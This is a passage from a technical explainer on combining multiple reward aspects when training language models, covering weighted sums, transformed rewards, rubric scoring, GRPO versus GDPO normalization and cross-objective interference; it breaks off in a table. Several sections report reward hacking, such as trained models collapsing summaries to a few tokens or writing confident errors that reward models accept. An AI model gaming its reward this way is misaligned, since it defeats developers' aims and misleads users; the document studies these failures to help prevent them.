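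Rewards from Bradley-Terry models have the same problem. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two responses on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each property. The second has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. A Bradley-Terry reward, measured relative to the reference, is the log-odds of beating it, so the first response gets 2.2 + 2.2 and the second gets −0.2 + 4.6. Both totals are 4.4, so training on the plain sum would not favour either.

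### Outcomes that no fixed weights select

Some balanced outcomes lose under every weight vector. Take three imaginary models with average scores for correctness and clarity: X has 4 and 1, Y has 1 and 4, and Z has 2.2 on both. All three are on the Pareto front, since none of them is at least as good as another on both aspects. Their weighted sums are:

| Weight on correctness | X | Y | Z | Highest |
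|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | Y |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | Y |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | X and Y |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | X |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | X |

On a graph with correctness on one axis and clarity on the other, a straight line from X to Y passes through (2.5, 2.5), and Z lies below it. A weight vector defines a set of parallel lines, each joining points with the same weighted total. The best model lies on the outermost line that contains any model. Whatever the weights, that line passes through X or Y and above Z. If Z scored 2.8 on both aspects, it would lie outside the line from X to Y and would win for any correctness weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

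Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. A weighted sum can select only points on the convex hull of the attainable outcomes, which is the shape a tight string would make around them. Where the Pareto front curves inwards, no fixed weights select the points in the hollow. They expect such hollows in reinforcement learning on language models because the scores depend on the model's parameters in a highly non-linear way, so they argue for weights that change during training.

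A counterargument applies when the points are average scores of whole models. A system that used X for half its answers and Y for the other half would average 2.5 on both aspects, which is better than Z. A single policy can in principle mix two styles of answer this way, which fills in the hollow. But each reader would get an answer that was either wrong or hard to follow, and the averages would hide this. When the points are responses to a single prompt, no such mixture exists, and Z always loses.

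Lu and colleagues' fixed-weight runs don't directly show a hollow in the trade-off front. The runs used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With half the weight on accuracy, the model averaged 83.2% accuracy, 701 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.962. With a quarter of the weight on accuracy, it averaged 83.7%, 650 tokens and 0.970. The second run was slightly better on all three measures, so the difference between the runs was not a trade-off along a front, and halving the weight on accuracy did not reduce accuracy.

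### Minimums, thresholds and switches

One way to prevent offsetting is to score a response by its worst aspect, $R = \min_i s_i$. This rule gives response C a 0 and selects Z, whose lowest score is 2.2, over X and Y, whose lowest scores are 1. But it gives A and B the same reward, 2, although their faults differ, and improving any aspect other than the worst does not raise the reward. The rule also treats a 2 as equally bad on every aspect, whereas in HelpSteer2 a 2 is unusually bad for coherence but not for correctness.

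A threshold rule applies the weighted sum only to responses that reach a minimum score on some aspect. With a safety threshold of 3, C is excluded and B wins. The threshold is hard to set. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that an earlier method, from Moskovitz and colleagues, needed ground-truth scores to find it. A small scoring error can also decide whether the other qualities of a response near the threshold count.

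Meta trained Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, by switching between separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. If a prompt was likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward came from the safety model. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. Under this rule, helpfulness could not make up for a low safety score. But on risky prompts helpfulness added nothing to the reward, so a careful, useful answer had no advantage over a refusal with the same safety score.

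### Transforming rewards before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues keep the sum but change what goes into it. Their transformed reward is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is a Bradley-Terry reward for property $i$, $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The formula follows from a definition of the goal:

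1. A response counts as good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference response. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$.
2. The trained model should produce the responses that the original model would have produced, given that they are good. This means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good.
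3. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability by $e^{u/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the two agree if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good.
4. If judgements of the different properties are independent for a given response, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum.

The transformed reward rises almost in step with the original below the reference and soon flattens above it. If a response's chance of beating the reference goes from 99% to 99.9%, the plain reward makes the response about ten times as probable relative to the original model, while the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as probable. For the balanced and lopsided responses, which tied at 4.4, the transformed sum favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8.

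Responses B and C show how the same function treats a very low score, although their scores are ratings and not log-odds. Both have an unweighted sum of 16, but with a reference score of 2 on every aspect, B gets −1.57 and C gets −2.63. C is lower because its four excellent scores cannot make up for its 0 on safety.

The researchers tested the method with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both properties. They compared the method with weighted sums, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best result. The transformed sum did better, both in PPO training and when they sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward. PPO models trained with it also had more balanced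 scores on the two properties.

Part of the benefit came from less reward hacking. In tests with one reward at a time, models trained on untransformed rewards increasingly wrote lists or told users to consult a professional, and the transformation greatly reduced both behaviors. When the researchers sampled responses without training, reward hacking was unlikely to explain much of the gain, which probably came from how the rewards combine.

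The test somewhat favours the transformation, because a win required success on both properties, which the formula is designed to achieve. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum. The independence assumption is also doubtful if raters show halo effects. Developers must still choose the reference rewards, which serve the same purpose as weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that term flatten sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. For PPO, the researchers set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the original model's responses, after finding that the plain sum worked best with a helpfulness weight of 0.6.

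The log-sigmoid function needs a reference response because Bradley-Terry rewards are not comparable across prompts. A curve that flattened at the same reward for every prompt would level off on some prompts before the model had improved on them. In a test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid function without a reference did worse than the plain reward, and subtracting the reference response's reward without applying the function made no difference.

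### Weighted rubrics

The five aspects in the worked example apply to every prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and each criterion has its own weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually working from a reference answer. They compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results:

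$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and gives the response one overall score from 1 to 10.

The explicit weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and a dose of about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends a much larger dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. That is higher than the score of a response that gives the formula and the right dose, avoids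 the pitfall and explains nothing else, which is 2.9/5.3, or 0.55.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on both kinds of reward. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on a multiple-choice science test. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with rewards from a judge with no rubric, it gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science test. They conclude that fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle".

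However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. Explicit aggregation records only whether a response meets each criterion, while the overall score can also reflect how well it does so. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, which may have favoured policies that matched its biases. Like a single preference label, an overall score also does not show how much each criterion counted.

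Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of criteria mattered more than the weights. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training with complete rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The researchers consider the labels' effect minimal.

Rubrics can discourage undesirable properties by rewarding their absence. Gunjal and colleagues word pitfalls positively, so that a response earns credit for avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with explicit negative weights. A response earns $|w_j|$ for each negative criterion it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and ranks responses the same way as subtracting the weight of each fault would.

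If the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, the spread of the scores matters again. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores computed as the judge's log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For each criterion, it defines the gain $\Delta_k$ as the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that do not. Meeting criterion $k$ then adds about $w_k\Delta_k$ to the reward, whatever importance $w_k$ was meant to express. On one dataset, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

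Suppose three criteria have equal weights and gains of 30, 10 and 10. A response that meets only the first gains 30 before averaging, and one that meets the other two gains 20, so the response that meets fewer criteria wins. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

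Here $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $S_i$ is the number of criteria it meets, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the remaining error in the judge's score. The first term favours the response that meets more criteria, the second reflects the unequal gains, and the third is noise. A small judge model ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, but 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

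Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of response groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Standardizing aspect scores carries the same risk.

Clipping worked better. For each group of responses, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score across all criteria, and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This prevents one extreme score on a single criterion from deciding the ranking. Clipping raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.2%. A writing model trained with GRPO on the clipped reward scored 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 for the plain sum and 43.3 before training. The scores for the two rewards are averages over three runs each. But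 clipping limits low scores as well as high ones, so a grave failure counts no more than an ordinary one, and clipping would do little to stop response C from winning.

A better judge improved the rankings more than clipping did. Replacing the small judge with a stronger one raised the plain sum's result from 75.3% to 84.9%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also focuses on the judge, keeping the rubric fixed and training on several judges' scores, with their disagreement as part of the signal.

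Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the importance weights supplied with the dataset and with weights learned by a small network. Relative to equal weights, the supplied weights lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups in four of ten settings, while the learned weights raised it in nine. However, the correct order depended only on how many criteria each response met, so every criterion counted equally, and weights that treat some criteria as more important could hardly be expected to reproduce it. The learned weights probably did better because they corrected for the judge's uneven scoring, and their success is weak evidence of which criteria matter most to readers.

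## Reinforcement learning on a weighted reward

In a training step with GRPO, several aspect scores become a single number per response, and the update uses only that number. Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt and a reward model scores each from 0 to 4 on correctness and clarity. The developer has given correctness a weight of 0.7 and clarity a weight of 0.3:

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Weighted sum | Advantage |
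|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | +1.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | +0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | −1.24 |

The four sums average 2.65 and have a standard deviation of 1.09, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update therefore favours responses 1 and 2 over responses 3 and 4. All the tokens in a response share its advantage, so the clear wording of response 3 becomes less probable along with its errors. In the next step, the updated policy generates new responses, and the calculation repeats with new means and standard deviations.

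### Summing first or normalizing first

GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding the results, a method they call group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization.

GRPO can give a response the same advantage for winning on two rewards as for winning on one. A simple example has two responses and two equally weighted rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the better response scores 1 on one reward and both responses score 0 on the other, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the better response instead scores 1 on both rewards and the other response scores 0 on both, the totals are 0 and 2. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1.

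GDPO normalizes each reward first. A reward on which the responses differ contributes −1 and +1, and a reward on which they tie contributes nothing. The advantages are −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 because they use the sample standard deviation, but the ratio is the same.)

GDPO then normalizes again, this time across the whole batch of prompts. This keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards, and it preserves the two-to-one ratio because all prompts share the same divisor. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

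Normalizing first can also separate responses whose totals are equal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second. They expect non-zero advantages, but their formula gives zero for all three because the two sets of normalized rewards are opposites and cancel.

A group of four does show the effect. Suppose one response earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns neither. GRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO, before the batch step, gives 0.73 to the response with the rarer reward and 0.42 to the other two. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains image-captioning models, proves in general that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same weighted sum, while separate normalization usually can.

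Normalizing each reward separately also removes most of the effect of differences in spread. In the opening example, correctness has a standard deviation of 1.5 and clarity has one of 1. Under GRPO, correctness has 3.5 times as much influence on the sum as clarity, although its weight is only 2.3 times as large. Under GDPO, it has 2.3 times as much influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already identified that GRPO's bias towards high-variance rewards makes reward hacking possible, and proposed rescaling each reward by its variance.

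### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked the format of the output. The other, from −3 to 3, compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones. They trained each model five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO, and tested the results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Using GDPO instead of GRPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%, and its share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

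Besides separating wins on one reward from wins on two, GDPO probably raised the influence of the format reward, because the correctness reward has six times its range. A developer could also raise that influence under GRPO with a larger format weight, so these gains don't show that the separation made the difference.

A simpler change is to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the two-response example, the advantages are then ±0.5 for one win and ±1 for two. But on the tool-calling task, models trained this way scored 0% on format.

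The second task was competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam. "Too long" is the share of answers that exceeded the limit.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
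| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods drastically shortened the answers and lowered accuracy on this exam, though GDPO lowered it less. The smallest model also did better with GDPO on all four other mathematics tests. Its correctness began to decline after about 400 steps of GRPO training but kept rising under GDPO. For the two larger models on those four tests, GRPO was more accurate in four of the eight comparisons, GDPO was more accurate in three, and they tied in one. Every difference was less than one point. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all eight comparisons.

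GDPO's advantage on programming problems depended on the number of rewards. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the pass rate of DeepSeek-R1-7B by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four test sets. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

### When one reward is easier to earn

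The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached nearly the full length score within the first 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness score fell. To test smaller weights on length as a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly increased only at 0.25.

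A short calculation suggests why the weight had to fall so far. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ when it writes as much as it likes, and with probability $q$ when it stays within the limit. With a length weight of $w$, the expected weighted sum is $p$ for a long answer and $q + w$ for a short one. Short answers therefore earn more whenever

$$w > p - q$$

With a weight of 0.5, a long answer is worth writing only if the extra length raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, which must be rare. With a weight of 0.25, the extra length has to add 25 points. (GDPO weights the rewards after normalizing them, so the calculation is only approximate there.)

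Changing the reward worked better than changing the weight. In the conditioned version, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. A short answer then has an expected reward of $q(1 + w)$, and it beats a long one only when

$$w > \frac{p - q}{q}$$

If a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with a short answer and 30% with a long one, the original reward favours the short answer at any length weight above 0.2, while the conditioned reward favours it only above 2. For an easy problem with probabilities of 80% and 90%, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.125, so both rewards still favour the short answer at every weight in the experiment. Conditioning thus allows long answers mainly on problems that need them.

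The results fit this account. Conditioning the reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% from before training, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 1.4% on the easier MATH test. GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, with the share of overlong answers rising steadily as the length weight was lowered from 1 to 0.25.

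### Later comparisons with GRPO

Other researchers have since compared the two methods, with mixed results. *Two is better than one* (2026) supports GDPO. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, normalizing the rewards separately produced accuracy that peaked at 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then held steady. When the researchers combined the rewards before normalizing, accuracy peaked lower and then drifted down. They attribute this to the reward with the larger variance dominating the total.

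Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained programming models of four sizes on seven rewards, using both GRPO and GDPO. GDPO was clearly ahead only at 7 billion parameters, where the model trained with it solved 48.9% of problems at the first attempt, averaged over four tests, against 47.3% with GRPO. The two methods tied at 26.0% at 0.5 billion parameters and were nearly equal at 1.5 billion (35.4% with GDPO, 35.6% with GRPO) and 3 billion (43.4% and 43.3%).

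Hu and colleagues' own method did best at every size, with 51.5% at 7 billion. It subtracts the mean from the total reward, as GRPO does, but divides by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards correlate:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group, and a reward that does not vary counts as zero. In the example with two responses, a win on one reward gives ±0.5 divided by 1, and a win on both gives ±1 divided by 2 because all four correlations equal 1. The advantages are ±0.5 in both cases, so this method, like GRPO, does not distinguish between them. The method's success is evidence that this distinction matters less than Liu and colleagues' argument implies.

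Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, returned to tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With two rewards, accuracy on held-out prompts was 0.479 for GRPO and 0.474 for GDPO. With three rewards, it was 0.397 for GRPO and 0.446 for GDPO, though GRPO's results varied far more between runs. With four rewards, GRPO scored 0.521 and 0.517 in two runs, and GDPO scored 0.517 and 0.515. These runs are not an exact replication of the original experiments because they used only 32 responses per step and different rewards.

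A weakness in separate normalization may explain part of this. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences, including meaningless ones. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that earned it. When all the responses in a group had the correct format, GDPO still stretched these slight differences to the same scale as any other reward. The problem is milder for rewards of 0 or 1. In a group of 16, a reward that only one response earns has about half the standard deviation of one that eight earn, so it counts for about twice as much.

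Olaleye and colleagues also tried to correct for correlation between rewards. If accuracy and format rise and fall together, adding them counts their shared variation twice. Their method first transforms the normalized rewards so that they no longer correlate. But this can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With two rewards weighted $a > b > 0$, the policy earns more by lowering the second reward once the correlation exceeds

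$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the correlation started near 0.98, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. On tool calling with three and four rewards, the method reached a higher weighted training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but it was no more accurate on held-out prompts. A higher weighted training reward is therefore weak evidence that one way of combining rewards is better than another.

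Normalizing first seems to help most with stability and with secondary aspects such as format and length. The evidence that it also makes models more accurate is less consistent, and nearly all of it comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. It is unclear how the method behaves with noisy scores for helpfulness or clarity.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards, so conflicting preferences pull the same update in different directions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents to talk with dementia patients, objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards. It also objects that GDPO sums the rewards from all turns of a conversation, which gives the policy no information about which turn helped.

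### How the total can rise while an aspect falls

Of the two explanations of the seasons in the first section, response A scores 5 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and response B scores 3 and 5. With a weight of 0.5 on each score, their totals are 3.5 and 4.0. Suppose a policy starts by writing each response half the time, and every training step multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its total and $\eta$ is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\eta = 1$, the policy writes B 99.3% of the time after ten steps. The average total has risen from 3.75 to 4.0, but average correctness has fallen from 4.0 to 3.0.

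Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a general rule for such cases. For a small step, the new probability of a response is about $p(y)\,[1 + \eta(R(y) - \bar R)]$, where $\bar R$ is the average total. Multiplying by the score $s_m$ on aspect $m$ and adding over all responses gives the change in that aspect's average:

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[s_m] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(s_m, R) = \eta\Big(w_m \mathrm{Var}(s_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(s_m, s_j)\Big)$$

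The covariance is positive if responses with higher totals also tend to score higher on the aspect. The first term in the brackets is the aspect's own contribution, which is never negative when the weight is positive. The second term comes from the other aspects and is negative if responses that do well on them tend to do badly on this one. If the second term is negative and larger in size than the first, the aspect's average score falls. The average total still rises, because it changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$.

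At the start of the example, correctness has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −1.5 with clarity. With equal weights, the covariance of correctness with the total is $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. If the correctness weight is $w$ and the clarity weight is $1 - w$, this covariance is $2.5w - 1.5$, so correctness rises only when its weight exceeds 0.6, which is also the weight at which A overtakes B.

The covariance depends on which responses the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy also writes a response C, which scores 5 on both aspects, but only 1% of the time. Training would eventually favour C because it has the highest total. At first, however, the covariance depends mostly on A and B, so correctness falls. An aspect can therefore decline during training even when the best available response doesn't trade it off against the others.

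Training on a weighted reward can improve one aspect while another gets worse, which Lu and Jiang call cross-objective interference. They count an aspect as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another aspect improves. They trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own. Of the 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the aspect that fell in all 19. The two Qwen2.5 models accounted for 18 of those 19 runs, while a Qwen3 model of similar size mostly improved on all three aspects. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference.

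Other tasks showed the same pattern. When the researchers used fixed reward weights to train a model on programming problems, the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose, but their coverage score fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained on all three aspects with fixed weights. Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when they trained on accuracy alone and by 0.141 when they trained on all three aspects. The other two rewards therefore caused more than half of the larger drop.

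The covariance did not predict every decline. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts, and it fell as predicted. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.50 to 0.36, and coverage in the summaries also fell, although their covariances with the total were almost never negative. The rule describes a single small step in which each response's probability can change freely. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so shortening answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another.

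Lu and Jiang offer a second explanation for the difference between models. Training can stall at solutions that favour the easy aspects if the model rarely writes the best response, or if the updates for different tokens cancel one another. Their proof assumes that the updates for the tokens in a good response mostly reinforce one another. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and depends on the model.

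### COVER

Lu and Jiang turned the covariance rule into a method called COVER, which raises an aspect's weight when its covariance is low. After each update it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, it calculates the covariance between the responses' scores on an aspect and the strength with which the update pushed each response up or down. It then averages over the prompts in the batch.
2. It combines this with earlier batches in a moving average $\bar c_m$, because a single batch is noisy.
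3. It compares the average with a target $c_m^*$ chosen by the developer. The shortfall is $\delta_m = \max(0,\, c_m^* - \bar c_m)$.
4. It multiplies the aspect's weight by $e^{\eta_\lambda \delta_m}$, where $\eta_\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment.

COVER never lowers a weight directly, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total. If every aspect meets its target, the weights don't change. With a target above zero, COVER can raise an aspect's weight before the covariance turns negative.

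On the mathematics problems, the result depended heavily on the target for accuracy. These are averages for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

The covariance for accuracy normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16. It never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so at those targets COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, in effect following a schedule. With a target of 0.40, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. It would be more informative to compare COVER at these targets with training that gives accuracy a large fixed weight from the start. Even the best result was well below the 0.535 from training on accuracy alone.

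On programming problems, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again with some loss of conciseness. It did little harm where all aspects were already improving together. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy was 0.830 with COVER and 0.848 with fixed weights. COVER could not prevent or reverse the collapse of the news summaries, and on a 7-billion-parameter model only one of the targets worked reliably. Lu and Jiang conclude that the method suits gradual declines, because it needs time to shift the weights.

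### Reward hacking and faulty scores

Length was the easiest aspect to improve in both sets of experiments. Almost any model can shorten its answers, but solving more problems requires finding better ones. When Lu and Jiang trained their model on conciseness alone, it ended with an accuracy of zero. A weighted sum rewards easy gains even when they are unrelated to the developer's main purpose, so the policy tends to make those gains first.

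Such behaviour can occur even when the scores are correct. A four-token summary, for example, deserves a high score for conciseness. It may also score well on faithfulness, but only because it contains almost no claims that could be false. If the faithfulness score is meant to measure how accurately a summary reports the article, it is too generous to nearly empty summaries. A developer could correct this by rewarding faithfulness only above some level of coverage, as Liu and colleagues did with length and correctness.

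Learned reward models can also be over-optimized, meaning that the measured reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Using several reward models may not prevent this, because they can overrate the same responses. In their review of earlier research, Olaleye and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors among reward models trained on similar data.

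As with related rating errors, averaging reward models doesn't remove the errors they share. If five reward models each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $0.45\sigma$ when the errors are independent. When every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is $0.77\sigma$, and adding more models can't bring it below $0.71\sigma$. Training makes this worse because it selects responses for which the remaining error is large and positive.

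Over-optimization is also a concern when each reward model scores a different aspect. According to Olaleye and colleagues' review, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the correlation between the component reward models affects the point at which over-optimization begins. A developer who finds a safe limit for the helpfulness score therefore can't assume it still holds after adding a correctness score.

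The covariance rule helps to separate problems that new weights can solve from those that need better scores. It applies to any property of a response, including true correctness $c$, which nobody measures directly. If $\hat c$ is the correctness score that the reward model gives, true correctness changes in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, R) = w_{\hat c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, \hat c) + \sum_{j} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, s_j)$$

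where the sum covers the other aspects. As long as the score still distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones, $\mathrm{Cov}(c, \hat c)$ is positive, and a larger weight on correctness can outweigh the pull of the others. The falling accuracy in Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs was a problem of this kind, since a program checked the answers, and there more weight on accuracy did help.

If the policy has learned to write confident errors that the reward model accepts, the covariance between the score and true correctness may be zero or negative. A larger weight on the score then doesn't improve true correctness, or lowers it further. A larger weight also doesn't help if every response in a group gets the same score, or if the aspect has no score.

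A developer can often tell whether the problem lies in the weights or in an aspect's score by having people, or a judge not used in training, check a sample of responses. If the aspect's score falls while the total reward rises, different weights may help. If the score rises but the check shows that responses got worse on that aspect, the score needs repair.

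## Putting aspect weights into direct preference optimization

GRPO uses a numerical reward for every response, so a weighted sum fits into it directly. DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected response, and its loss has no explicit reward to weight. Some researchers therefore use the weighted sum to decide which response counts as chosen, while others use it to scale parts of the loss. Another option is to take the preference labels from one aspect and use scores on the other aspects to shift the loss.

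### Choosing the pairs

The simplest of these methods leaves the loss alone. Li and colleagues, who built the sentence-by-sentence dataset HelpSteer-2D, use it in the iterative version of their training method, 2D-DPO. Each round has the same steps:

1. The current model writes four responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model trained on HelpSteer-2D scores every sentence on the five aspects.
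3. Li and colleagues' rules for whole responses, described earlier, turn the sentence scores into one score per aspect.
4. The weighted sum uses 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the others. The response with the highest sum becomes the chosen one, and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pairs.

Suppose the four responses to one prompt have these scores after step 3:

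| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Completeness | Clarity | Weighted sum | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.44 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.19 | 3.22 |
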